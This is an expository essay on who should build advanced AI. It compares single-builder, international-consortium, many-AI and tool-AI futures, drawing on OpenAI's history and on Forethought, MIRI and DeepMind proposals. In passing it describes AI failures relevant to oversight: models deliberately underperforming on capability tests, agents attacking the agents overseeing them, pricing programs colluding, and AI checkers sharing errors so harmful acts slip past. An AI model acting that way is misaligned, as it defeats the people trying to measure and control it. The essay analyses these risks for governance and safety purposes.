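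Musk had described his terms differently a week earlier. He wrote that he would control the company at first but would soon have a quarter of the influence, on a board of about sixteen. He answered the September email nine minutes after it arrived, saying he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying.

These emails help show whether the people who run AI companies believe what they publish, which is hard to tell from their essays. Altman's 2015 messages are weak evidence, because he was courting a rich donor who already feared Google. The September 2017 email is much better evidence, because Sutskever and Brockman risked losing Musk's funding by sending it. OpenAI had an obvious interest in publishing that email, but it also appears in the court exhibits, with a small difference in one sentence.

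The two men also told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation". The plan to have a trustworthy company win depends on a trustworthy leader, and two insiders who had worked closely with both candidates weren't sure of either. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the jurors didn't have to decide who would have been the better guardian of AGI.

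OpenAI responded to this problem in its 2018 Charter by promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited this clause, along with a cap on its shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome.

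The clause makes sense only if there is a definite point at which AGI has been achieved, and reaching it first matters far more than reaching it second. It is also hard to apply. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was value-aligned and closer to AGI. Its founders' distrust of DeepMind, the most likely rival at the time, suggests they might not have judged it value-aligned. Two companies a few months apart could each believe they were ahead. Nobody outside OpenAI can enforce the clause.

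Altman's 2026 principles include no promise to step aside, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. Desmarais also quotes a blog post from the same month, in which Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution is to share the technology widely so that no one has the ring.

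If a company can't judge its own trustworthiness, a government could do so through licensing. A company would need a licence to train or release its strongest models, and the regulator could refuse or withdraw it. Anthropic recently gave members of Congress a draft bill along these lines. It would let the Commerce Department halt the training or use of a model that might cause more than $1 billion in losses, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Companies would have to undergo at least two independent safety evaluations a year.

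Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, object that such rules would burden new developers most and let established companies capture their regulator. Licences usually do favour companies that can afford lawyers. But anyone who believes that the first AGI will settle everything should want to keep careless newcomers out, so the burden on new developers is close to the purpose of the rules.

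### One joint project

Brockman expected the government to take over eventually. In July 2017 he wrote to Musk that OpenAI would have to be a research nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit with its own hardware from 2018, and after that a "Government project (when: ??)".

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would be running the main AGI effort by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence or protect it from spies. *Against Racing to AGI*, a post that opposes this view, quotes his claim that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Aschenbrenner still envisions a race, but between states instead of companies. He wants the United States to be far enough ahead of China that it can slow down near the end and make its AI safe.

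Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether merging Western AGI projects would reduce racing. A merger would presumably reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project would still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies too. Competition also has some safety benefits, for example when companies look for faults in each other's models.

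The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose American companies would reach AGI in 24 months and Chinese ones in 30, and that pooling all the chips in a country cuts the time by a third. If only the Americans merge their projects, they finish in 16 months and their lead grows from 6 months to 14. If China does the same, it finishes in 20 months and the American lead shrinks to 4. Whenever both sides speed up by the same factor, the lead shrinks, which leaves the leader less time for safety work. Forethought lists other ways the plan could backfire, including more bureaucracy, less innovation, or a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Politicians who had promoted the project as a way to beat China might also find it hard to pause when it mattered most.

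Security involves a similar trade-off. A single project has fewer systems to protect and can use the government's best defences, but it is also a more tempting target, so spies would probably try harder and start earlier. Forethought concludes that the overall effect of centralising is very unclear, but guesses that centralising would be bad because it concentrates power.

An international project might spread that power. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, which many countries fund and share. Hassabis suggested a CERN for AI about ten years ago. But CERN has never faced the main difficulty, the need for a monopoly, because no country would have gained power over the others by finding the Higgs boson first. A 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would make the consortium the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI,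 with a moratorium on everyone else.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is much more detailed and includes a draft treaty. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries essential to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, so that China might agree to join. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, hire one or more AI companies to do the work, and pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than companies would otherwise attempt.

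Countries outside the project that agreed to stop training frontier models would get cheap access, a share of the equity and a commitment not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all trade in AI. The proposal's tradeoff is that the larger training runs would make AGI arrive sooner, but the project could stop and start when it chose.

The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, enough to win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as releasing the model's weights or changing the AI's basic aims, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders. The two-thirds vote could be a weak restraint on the United States, because outside investors could buy 23 percent of the equity but only countries could vote. If companies bought all 23 percent and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would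 have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 percent, enough to pass the two-thirds vote alone. The founders' agreement is the stronger rule, since any four founders could block a decision.

The model for this is Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its partners ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, domestic satellite systems began to compete with it in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. It is therefore a precedent for a temporary monopoly. Forethought asks only for "at least a short-term monopoly", which would be enough if the dangerous period is short.

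It isn't obvious why the United States would agree. Forethought's reasons include shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips, and the chipmaking countries could threaten to withhold their machines. Forethought concedes that many of these threats are "far outside the current realm of likelihood" and would become plausible only if governments believed that AGI was close. It published the proposal as unfinished work and doesn't plan to continue it.

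### Nobody, for now

In January 2018, when Musk was predicting that OpenAI would fail, Brockman wrote to him that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". Supporters of a ban apply this point to the argument over who should build superintelligence first. If nobody knows how to control it, a well-meaning company or a democratic consortium would lose control just as a careless company would.

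In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The one-sentence statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it. The statement can attract many kinds of signers because it doesn't specify who would enforce the ban or what counts as superintelligence.

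The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, proposed a draft international agreement a month later. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. Owners of more than about 16 top-end AI chips would have to keep them where inspectors could watch them.

Such a threshold is useful because large training runs are hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would need about 32 years to reach the limit, while a thousand would need 12 days at full speed. By outside estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the limit. Under the agreement, many existing AI applications could stay in use, but nobody could train another model on that scale.

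However, researchers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold becomes weaker every year. The institute would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. Research is much harder to check than data centres, which draw megawatts of electricity, because an idea can be written down in a notebook. The ban would also require governments to police what scientists study. The institute thinks the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it now, but acknowledges that the political will doesn't exist.

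Whether two rival powers could agree to such a ban depends on how much each thinks it could gain by racing alone. The numbers in this table are invented, and higher ones are better for us.

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3 | 0 |
| We race | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, holding back is the better choice for a side that is more than 50 percent sure the other will do the same, so inspections could make a ban work. But if winning alone is worth 4 instead of 2, racing is better whatever the other side does, and inspections can't change that. A government that pictures a benevolent AGI doing what its builders intended would put a higher value on winning alone than one that expects to lose control of its own superintelligence. The idea of a single benevolent AGI can therefore make a race harder to stop, even among people who want everyone to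 benefit.

### Altman's three endgames

In a private meeting in October 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three ways the industry thought AI development might end safely. The Information first reported this in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The fullest free account is 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, which is in Chinese. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) is a shorter account in English.

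Altman favours an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to enforce safety standards on AI developers. He, Brockman and Sutskever proposed such a body in May 2023, with powers to inspect systems, require audits and track computing power and energy use. Altman calls the CERN for AI the "Demis plan". Under it, the main companies would merge or pool their output and supply new models to the participating countries. In the "Eliezer plan", the first company whose AI can improve itself would use the resulting wealth to deprive every other developer of computing power and "melt everyone else's GPUs" (their AI chips). Altman called this plan "terrible" and said he included it only for completeness.

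The name is a little unfair to Yudkowsky. In a 2022 essay, he gave burning all GPUs as an example of the kind of drastic act that might be needed to stop others from building a dangerous AI, but said it wasn't what he would actually do. He now wants a ban, which isn't among Altman's endgames. According to 龙's sources, some employees took the name as a dig at Anthropic because Yudkowsky has ties to its leading figures.

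Altman reportedly said that OpenAI must decide within a year which endgame to push for. He said the regulator and the merger both need large-scale coordination among companies or governments, and that OpenAI must not give up ground in the meantime. Rivals who reason the same way will also keep racing until there is an agreement, which makes one harder to reach. This position also fits badly with OpenAI's Charter, in which the company still promises to stop competing under certain conditions.

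Two months later, on a podcast released on 6 December, Altman called for a stricter rule. He said governments would need to cap how far AI may surpass people in intelligence, so that people can still follow what is happening and foresee what comes next. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is Near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him as not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people. He wanted limits on "how fast and how far" it may go, and said this mattered more than letting everybody use new models before companies used them for automated research. He didn't think the limit would have to last forever, because he expects people to become smarter too.

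Such a limit would apply to what an AI can do, whoever builds it. That avoids the problem of choosing a trustworthy builder, but a regulator would have to measure the AI's abilities, and the AI may already be far better than people at one thing and worse at another. A model could also underperform on purpose, so the regulator would need a test that the model couldn't deliberately fail. According to the plan Altman and Pachocki published in June, Altman's own company intends to build an automated AI researcher, which is a step towards the self-improvement he wants to limit.

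### Concentration of power

Any plan for a single builder risks creating the dictatorship that OpenAI's founders wanted to avoid. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided post, argues that people should worry about one project building AGI first, even if they conclude that it is the best option available.

Anyone who wanted to seize a country used to need thousands of soldiers and officials, and enough of them could refuse. AIs that can do those people's work remove that protection. Forethought adds three reasons why the danger is greater with one project. The project could keep its best systems to itself, because no competitor would force it to sell them. Few outsiders would know enough to discover a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency in the AI to serve one person. A single project would also work more closely with the government, because there is "only one President",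 and each would find it harder to check the other.

Supporters of a single project can reply that power will concentrate anyway. A handful of companies lead the field now, and if AI starts to improve itself, one of them may pull away from the rest. A public project with formal checks might then be safer than a private one without them. Forethought disputes that centralisation is inevitable, and the argument also depends on the checks working.

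Lawmakers could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. They could also bar the project from lobbying, advertising or investing in the media. Forethought objected in 2024 that such rules would be easier to abandon than competition, because the rules are a matter of policy while companies compete to survive. It also asked what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the rules.

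The 2026 proposal is an attempt to answer that question with hardware. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to a kill switch for all of them. If engineers can make it work, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and split them between the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These safeguards are better than a promise because they don't depend on the strongest member's goodwill. But for the kill switch to work, a leader such as the Dutch prime minister or the South Korean president would have to be willing to shut down an ally's data centres, probably on uncertain evidence and before American troops reached the switch. Forethought still counts concentration of power among its main hesitations about the plan.

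The Manhattan Project, sometimes cited as reassurance, is weak evidence about the risk of a coup using AGI. The United States built the atomic bomb in a single secret project, and no general used it to take over the country. But an AGI could run ministries, guard prisons and read everyone's mail, which a bomb can't do.

The best reply to the objection is that more builders mean more chances of disaster. If each of five independent projects has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a dangerous AI, the chance that at least one will is 41 percent. But more builders also mean more chances of a friendly AGI. If each AGI has the 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assumed, the chance that at least one of five is friendly is also 41 percent. A single builder is safer if one bad AI can do irreparable harm before anyone stops it, but several are safer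 if one good AI can protect people from the rest.

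## What changes if people picture many AIs instead?

People who picture many AIs expect them to hold one another back, roughly as companies, courts and governments do now, so they don't have to find one builder whom everyone can trust. In this picture, people stay in control because no AI or owner is strong enough to overrule all the others. Several companies and countries build the systems, and the law deals mainly with how AIs and their owners treat one another. Nobody knows yet whether one AI or many is more likely, but governments can make it easier or harder for rivals to survive, so the picture already matters for policy.

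### Altman's trillion AIs

Altman argued for many AIs in an October 2026 podcast conversation with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, published as *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026). As Parekh quotes him, he would rather have "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one AI with an IQ of a trillion. He thinks society, despite its faults, is robust because a great many people check one another and work together. He used to worry that AI was heading towards one centralised mind. He now finds teams of agents that check and compete with one another more promising, and he wants OpenAI to push for them.

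Altman had already argued against concentration on political grounds. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* summarises a speech on India's part in AI, in which he said it would be ruinous for a single company or nation to hold the power of AI. 茄子 (2026), in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, a Chinese account of a July interview, reports his view that the central struggle of the AI age is between "AI authoritarianism" and freedom, and that every trade of freedom for safety has been a net loss in the long run. That last claim is too strong, since speed limits and controls on plutonium also trade some freedom for safety and have been worthwhile.

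A trillion AIs would be about 120 for every person alive. If everybody spent an hour a day supervising their share, each AI would get about 30 seconds of attention a day. Other AIs would therefore have to do most of the checking, and Altman's premise about people would have to be true of AIs too. People can restrain one another partly because they are roughly equal in strength, can't copy themselves and need other people's cooperation. AIs might meet none of these conditions. An AI that earned money could rent more chips and run more copies of itself, so a population that started out equal might not stay that way.

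The word "slightly" is supposed to preserve the rough equality, so somebody has to enforce a limit. On 30 November, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want AI labs to agree on how smart superintelligence may get, with safeguards in place before each step up. Altman's version of many AIs depends on an agreement among the few companies that could break it. He also doesn't rely on mutual checks alone. According to Parekh, he thinks that sandboxes (sealed environments for running an AI) and monitoring work only up to a point, and that people will eventually need real confidence that the models want humans to stay in control. This is still the alignment problem, although a single failure might do less damage with many AIs.

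### Who else wants many AIs, and why

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argues from history that the burden of proof falls on people who want one AI. His July 2026 essay *Two AI futures to choose from* contrasts a "Singleton" world, where safety comes from the impeccable design of one superintelligence, with a "Plural" world, where it comes from billions of people having powerful AI. He writes that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments.

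History is mixed on whether technologies should spread widely. Naam's examples of technologies that spread widely and did more good than harm are the printing press, the internet and mobile phones. But a commenter on the essay asks readers to imagine "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". Governments have deliberately kept nuclear weapons scarce, and few people think the world would be safer if every country had them. We can't tell from past technologies which group AI belongs to, because the same model can help write a novel or a computer virus.

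In the November interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) adds an economic argument. Language models lack the network effects that protected Windows, which became more useful as more people wrote software for it. Users can switch models very easily, so competition among several companies should prevent a monopoly, and models with openly available weights add further pressure. Switching may become harder, though, once an agent has handled someone's email, money and appointments for three years. Training costs also favour big companies, which can spread them over more customers.

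When asked what evidence would change his mind, Naam described a world where "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". His disagreement with supporters of a single project is therefore mostly factual, since many of them think such a world is only a few years away.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, has described what a world of many AIs would need to build. He introduced defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* in 2023. Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as "decentralized, democratic, and differentiated defensive acceleration". He wants society to speed up inventions that help defenders more than attackers. Wiblin and Harris (2024), in the interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, list four kinds. Two protect people and places,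 and range from fortifications and satellite internet to vaccines. The other two protect computers and the information people rely on. The idea has attracted some funding. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which produced the interview, used it to advertise a programme that pays founders of defensive start-ups their living costs for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000.

Buterin, a leading advocate of decentralisation, doubts that a world of many AIs would stay that way by itself. In *My techno-optimism* he drew on his experience with Ethereum, where keeping power dispersed had taken constant effort. In the 2024 interview he rejected calls to slow or pause AI. But by January 2025, according to Coinlive, he was proposing legal liability for AI's users, deployers and developers, and a worldwide "soft pause" to be held in reserve. The pause would work through industrial AI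 hardware and cut the world's available computing power by 90 percent or more for a year or two.

Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 2026) discusses the plan of letting trustworthy companies win. It replies to Scott Alexander, who had argued against "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), the view that people who think their AI company is reckless should quit and warn the world. Alexander wants to keep another plan possible, in which the companies that care about alignment race ahead, pause together just before AI becomes really dangerous, make one AI as safe as they can, and release it at the last moment before careless companies catch up.

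Buterin thinks this plan is equivalent to an openly domineering race, since both start from the belief that "we are the good guys". He applies a principle he learned from Alexander's own essays: prefer methods that would make the world better if everyone used them. By that test he favours logical debate, which helps people who are right, over a race, which helps whoever is fastest. His argument explains why a rival laboratory would never accept the plan, but it doesn't show that the plan would fail, because somebody still has to be in front if the careless companies are going to race whatever anyone else does.

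The economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, use "plurality" to mean many communities more than many machines. Their book *Plurality* (2024) is about technology that helps people cooperate across their differences. In RadicalxChange's *Why I Am a Pluralist*, Weyl admits that "cooperative liberal democratic pluralism" sounds like a platitude, and contrasts it with simple majority rule and plain capitalism. His examples of institutions with pluralist features include the American Constitution, which represents people in one chamber of Congress and states in the other.

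In *Plurality and 6pack.care*, Tang calls the defence against coordination failures "horizontal alignment" and presents it as a complement to the usual "vertical" problem of making an AI do what people intend. Taiwan tried something like it without advanced AI in 2015, when the government used an online tool called Polis to help write its rules for Uber. Participants voted on one another's statements, and the software grouped people who voted alike and highlighted the statements that won support across groups. AI agents could extend this to many agreements that are now too much trouble to make, by finding possible partners, negotiating for their owners and checking that everyone keeps to the deal.

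| Version | Who controls the AIs | Who builds them | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | The people running each one | OpenAI and its rivals | An agreed limit on how smart an AI may be |
| Naam | Everyone with access | Competing companies and open-weight developers | Broad access unless there is strong evidence against it |
| Buterin | Many groups, none of them dominant | Many groups, with defensive technology first | Liability, and a hardware pause for emergencies |
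| Weyl and Tang | Communities | Communities, public bodies and companies | Decisions need support across groups |

### When many agents add up to one

Researchers at Google DeepMind have used the picture of many AIs as a starting point for technical work. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observe that most safety methods assume one powerful system that one institution develops and tests. They describe another possibility, "patchwork AGI", in which a network of agents is generally intelligent although no single agent is.

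Their example is a financial report. One agent takes the job and asks a second to search for news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and income figures, a fourth writes code to analyse the trend, and the first agent writes the summary. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone. Cost also favours such groups, because a business won't pay for the best model when a cheap specialist is good enough. The network could gain general ability gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a better program for dividing up the work.

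One of their premises has already weakened. They wrote that most models could manage software tasks of less than three hours, but the best public models now reach about 27 hours on METR's tests. As single models need less help, the argument depends more on cost.

Patchwork AGI would be hard to notice because it has no launch date. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can solve and watching for stable clusters of agents that keep working together. Patchwork AGI is a problem for Altman's proposal because a trillion slightly superhuman AIs that can all hire one another might have much the same abilities as the one vast mind he wants to avoid. A limit on how smart each AI may be wouldn't prevent that. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes a separation of powers for economies of agents, identifies the same gap, because checking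 every agent separately doesn't establish that the whole system is safe.

### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues would put agents in a regulated market that is partly closed off from the internet, the banks and critical infrastructure. To enter, an agent needs an unforgeable identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity, as does any agent it creates. A tamper-proof ledger records what agents do. Before taking a risky job, an agent deposits a bond, which it forfeits if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. Agents also pay for harm to shared resources. For example, an agent that fills a common database with text that is 95 percent redundant would pay a high fee because it makes everyone else's searches worse. If transactions suddenly speed up, circuit breakers slow or stop activity, as they do on stock exchanges.

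These market rules are one of four layers of protection. The other three are minimum standards for each agent (such as a reliable off switch), continuous monitoring by people and AIs, and outside law, including liability, insurance and limits on how much computing power one group may collect. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the layers make up for one another's failures only if they fail for different reasons.

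They acknowledge other weaknesses. Safety checks take time and money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones. Agents would learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, so overseers would have to keep the triggers secret. Human reviewers might fail to keep up. Finally, the operators of the registry and the ledger would have great power, and a company, a government or the patchwork AGI itself might capture them. A market authority that no agent could escape would come close to Bostrom's singleton, however many agents traded under it. Nobody has built such a market, and many of the measures exist only as proposals.

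*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, predicts that if nobody designs the market, agents will start trading anyway, in an economy with few barriers between it and the human one. It cites the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped knock almost 1,000 points off the Dow Jones index within minutes. The index recovered most of the loss the same afternoon, but a crash among agents that also book freight and pay wages could do more lasting harm.

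Inequality is another problem. Preliminary studies suggest that stronger agents negotiate better deals for their users, so rich people with better agents could get richer on every transaction. *Virtual Agent Economies* borrows a remedy from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined an auction in which everyone starts with the same budget. Suppose two people's agents want the same holiday flat and each has 100 credits. If one agent gives way for 20 credits, its owner has 120 to spend on something that matters more to them. The result is fair in Dworkin's sense if neither person would rather have the other's share. But equal budgets don't make the agents equally good at bidding, and people without agents would have nobody to bid for them.

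### Are a trillion copies many AIs?

The agents in such a market might all be instances of one model. Tomašev and colleagues mention this as an advantage, because copies can cooperate with less conflict. The same trait makes copies bad at checking one another.

Suppose each AI checker misses one harmful act in ten. In some share of cases, all the checkers react identically, as copies would, and in the rest they err independently. The table shows how often a harmful act gets past every checker.

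| Number of checkers | Always independent | Identical in 30% of cases | Always identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 10 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 33 | 1 in 10 |

If checkers make some of the same errors, adding more soon stops helping, and a trillion would do no better than ten. Models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that guessed at random and were both wrong would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The figure comes from test questions in 2025 and may not hold for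 spotting sabotage, but it suggests that having several suppliers gives less protection than their number implies. A model trained on another model's outputs, a practice called distillation, is probably even less independent of it.

Economists estimate the effective number of suppliers in a market by squaring each company's percentage share, adding the squares, and dividing 10,000 by the total. If five companies supplied 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 percent of all AI agents, the squares would add up to 2,750, equivalent to about 3.6 companies of equal size, even if trillions of agents were running. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when the total exceeds 1,800.

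Relying on the same supplier is also risky when nothing malicious happens. Altman told Collison that Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, once went down inside the company. When Collison joked that everyone had forgotten how to code, Altman answered "not all the way", but said the outage had made people wonder.

A future would only count as having many AIs if they had different developers, training data and methods. People could then get more trustworthy answers by having two unrelated models argue in front of them, because the models would be less likely to collude. If neither of two powerful AIs could beat the other alone, people might also decide a conflict between them by siding with one. Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, two Stanford professors, have founded a start-up called Noeri that wants thousands of models to define the frontier. Noeri has raised $110 million, while OpenAI's 2025 funding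 round alone was worth up to 360 times as much.

### Conflict, collusion and misuse

Even AIs that really are independent can do harm together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides their possible failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents want the same thing but still get in each other's way, as in the paper's case study of driving agents that fail to coordinate because they haven't trained together. In conflict, they want different things, and in collusion, they cooperate when people need them not to. The paper also describes a case in which agents attacked, without any prompting, the agents overseeing them, which is a problem for plans that rely on AIs to oversee other AIs.

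Collusion can arise without an agreement. Tomašev and colleagues cite research by Calvano and colleagues in which simple pricing programs competed in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, and they punished a rival that cut its price. Competition law usually focuses on agreements between companies, and there was no agreement in this case.

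The objection about misuse rests partly on how small risks add up across many users. Suppose a billion people have access to a very capable model, and one in a million of them wants to kill a great many people. If each of those 1,000 people had a one-in-1,000 chance of success per year, the world should expect one successful attack a year. These numbers are invented, but they show how each remedy would help. Restricting access reduces the number of people who can use the model. Buterin's defensive technology reduces each attacker's chance of success, and cutting that chance tenfold would reduce the expected rate to one attack a decade.

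Naam would answer that defenders need access too, and recent experience with software partly supports him. In the autumn of 2026, researchers using AI found critical flaws in PHP, the language behind much of the web. PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October, and five days later SC Media UK had reported no mass exploitation. Altman told Collison that people hadn't used the models to check most of the code on the internet, and that he expects many more serious flaws to turn up. Software is a favourable case for Naam because a fix can reach millions of machines in days, whereas a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it.

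### Losing control without a takeover

Another objection applies even if every AI obeys its owner and none fight. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Once AIs can do this work more cheaply, institutions have less reason to keep people content. These effects could reinforce one another, since companies that have automated their work might lobby for laws that favour automation, and citizens who no longer produce much would have less power to resist.

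Mutual checks among AIs don't help prevent a gradual loss of human control, and competition may make it worse by making it harder for companies to keep human managers on principle. An expert whom Imagining the Digital Future consulted suggests that humans could lose control without noticing and dwindle over a generation. The same expert warns that some companies and governments might keep control of their own AIs and still fail to protect people from the pollution and wars that other AIs cause.

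Altman's argument for a trillion AIs relies on people keeping one another in check. But in his speech about India, he said that most of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centres by the end of 2028, though he allowed that he could be wrong. If he is right, people would be doing a minority of the thinking by then. Defenders of many AIs can reply that people would still vote, own property and have loyal AIs of their own, but these might not give them much influence.

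### The policies this picture favours

Someone who wants many AIs to keep one another honest should start with resilience, which means secure software, fast vaccine production and power grids that can run without AI. These measures help no matter who builds AGI, and they don't require anyone to agree on how many AIs there should be.

Identification is more contested, even among its supporters. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes identifiers that work without any central authority, including disposable ones for temporary agents. Three months later, *Distributional AGI Safety* called for a central registry. Lawmakers could also ban transactions with unregistered agents. Cryptography might protect some privacy, for example by letting an agent prove that it has enough money without revealing how much it has. But a registry that can trace every harmful act to an owner can probably trace harmless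 ones too.

Liability depends on identification, because a victim has to know whom to sue. When many agents cause a harm together, both DeepMind papers suggest following company law, which holds the firm responsible as a unit. Insurers would then charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them. This works for harms that a company could pay for, but it does little to deter harms that would bankrupt any company, including those that would leave nobody alive to sue.

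If anyone can download a model's weights and run them at home, its agents can operate without registering, posting bonds or obeying a circuit breaker. Regulators could still block unregistered agents where they spend money or connect to important systems. But that wouldn't stop someone from using a downloaded model to get a recipe for a pathogen, because they wouldn't need to enter the market.

Competition law is the most obvious tool. Regulators could block mergers between leading labs and, as *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends, promote open standards so that customers can take their agents elsewhere. But competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, which is roughly what Altman and Brockman are asking AI labs to do. A government could exempt agreements about safety, but a handful of companies would then decide together how capable everybody's AI may be.

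## What changes if people picture AI as a tool?

People who picture AI as a tool would rather have AIs that give users a result and let them decide what to do with it. They prefer this even to having many AIs that act and check one another. In this picture, people stay in control because they make every important decision themselves. Any competent company can build the tools, and the law deals mainly with how people use them, as it does with cars and medicines.

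Companies also use the idea as a slogan, as Amodei complained, but its serious proponents disagree about a lot, including whether AGI is possible.

### Tool AI and its critics

Holden Karnofsky proposed tool AI in 2012, while explaining why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, wouldn't recommend donations to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even if the institute wrote a "Friendly" goal for an AGI and 100 brilliant people checked the argument that it was safe. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

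Karnofsky's example of the alternative was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the best one and lets the driver choose another. He thought a tool and an agent differ in only one step. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so Karnofsky thought they could run even an AGI as a tool. He also thought it would have no reason to trick anyone, since its instructions wouldn't reward it for getting its advice accepted.

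He also answered the objection that some team would build an agent anyway to gain power over the others. He wrote that anyone that reckless would hardly slow down to make the agent Friendly, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Even the earliest version of the tool AI idea therefore needed somebody to police the people who would rather have an agent.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that nearly everybody would want an AI that acts for them rather than one that only advises. Drivers, for example, want directions only so that they can arrive. Having a person approve every step also slows the work down. Suppose an AI spends 50 minutes on a job and a person spends 10 minutes approving it. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, the job takes 15 minutes, and approval takes up two-thirds of that. No improvement in the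 AI can bring the total below 10 minutes, so a rival who drops the approval will be faster.

The people also become worse at checking. Branwen's example is advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of their human member's mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

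Branwen also makes the less obvious claim that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up, and these choices make it better at answering questions as well as at acting. It can also do anything a tool does by taking no other action, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool. This is a good argument about capability, but a hospital that has to answer for mistakes may still prefer the less capable system. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

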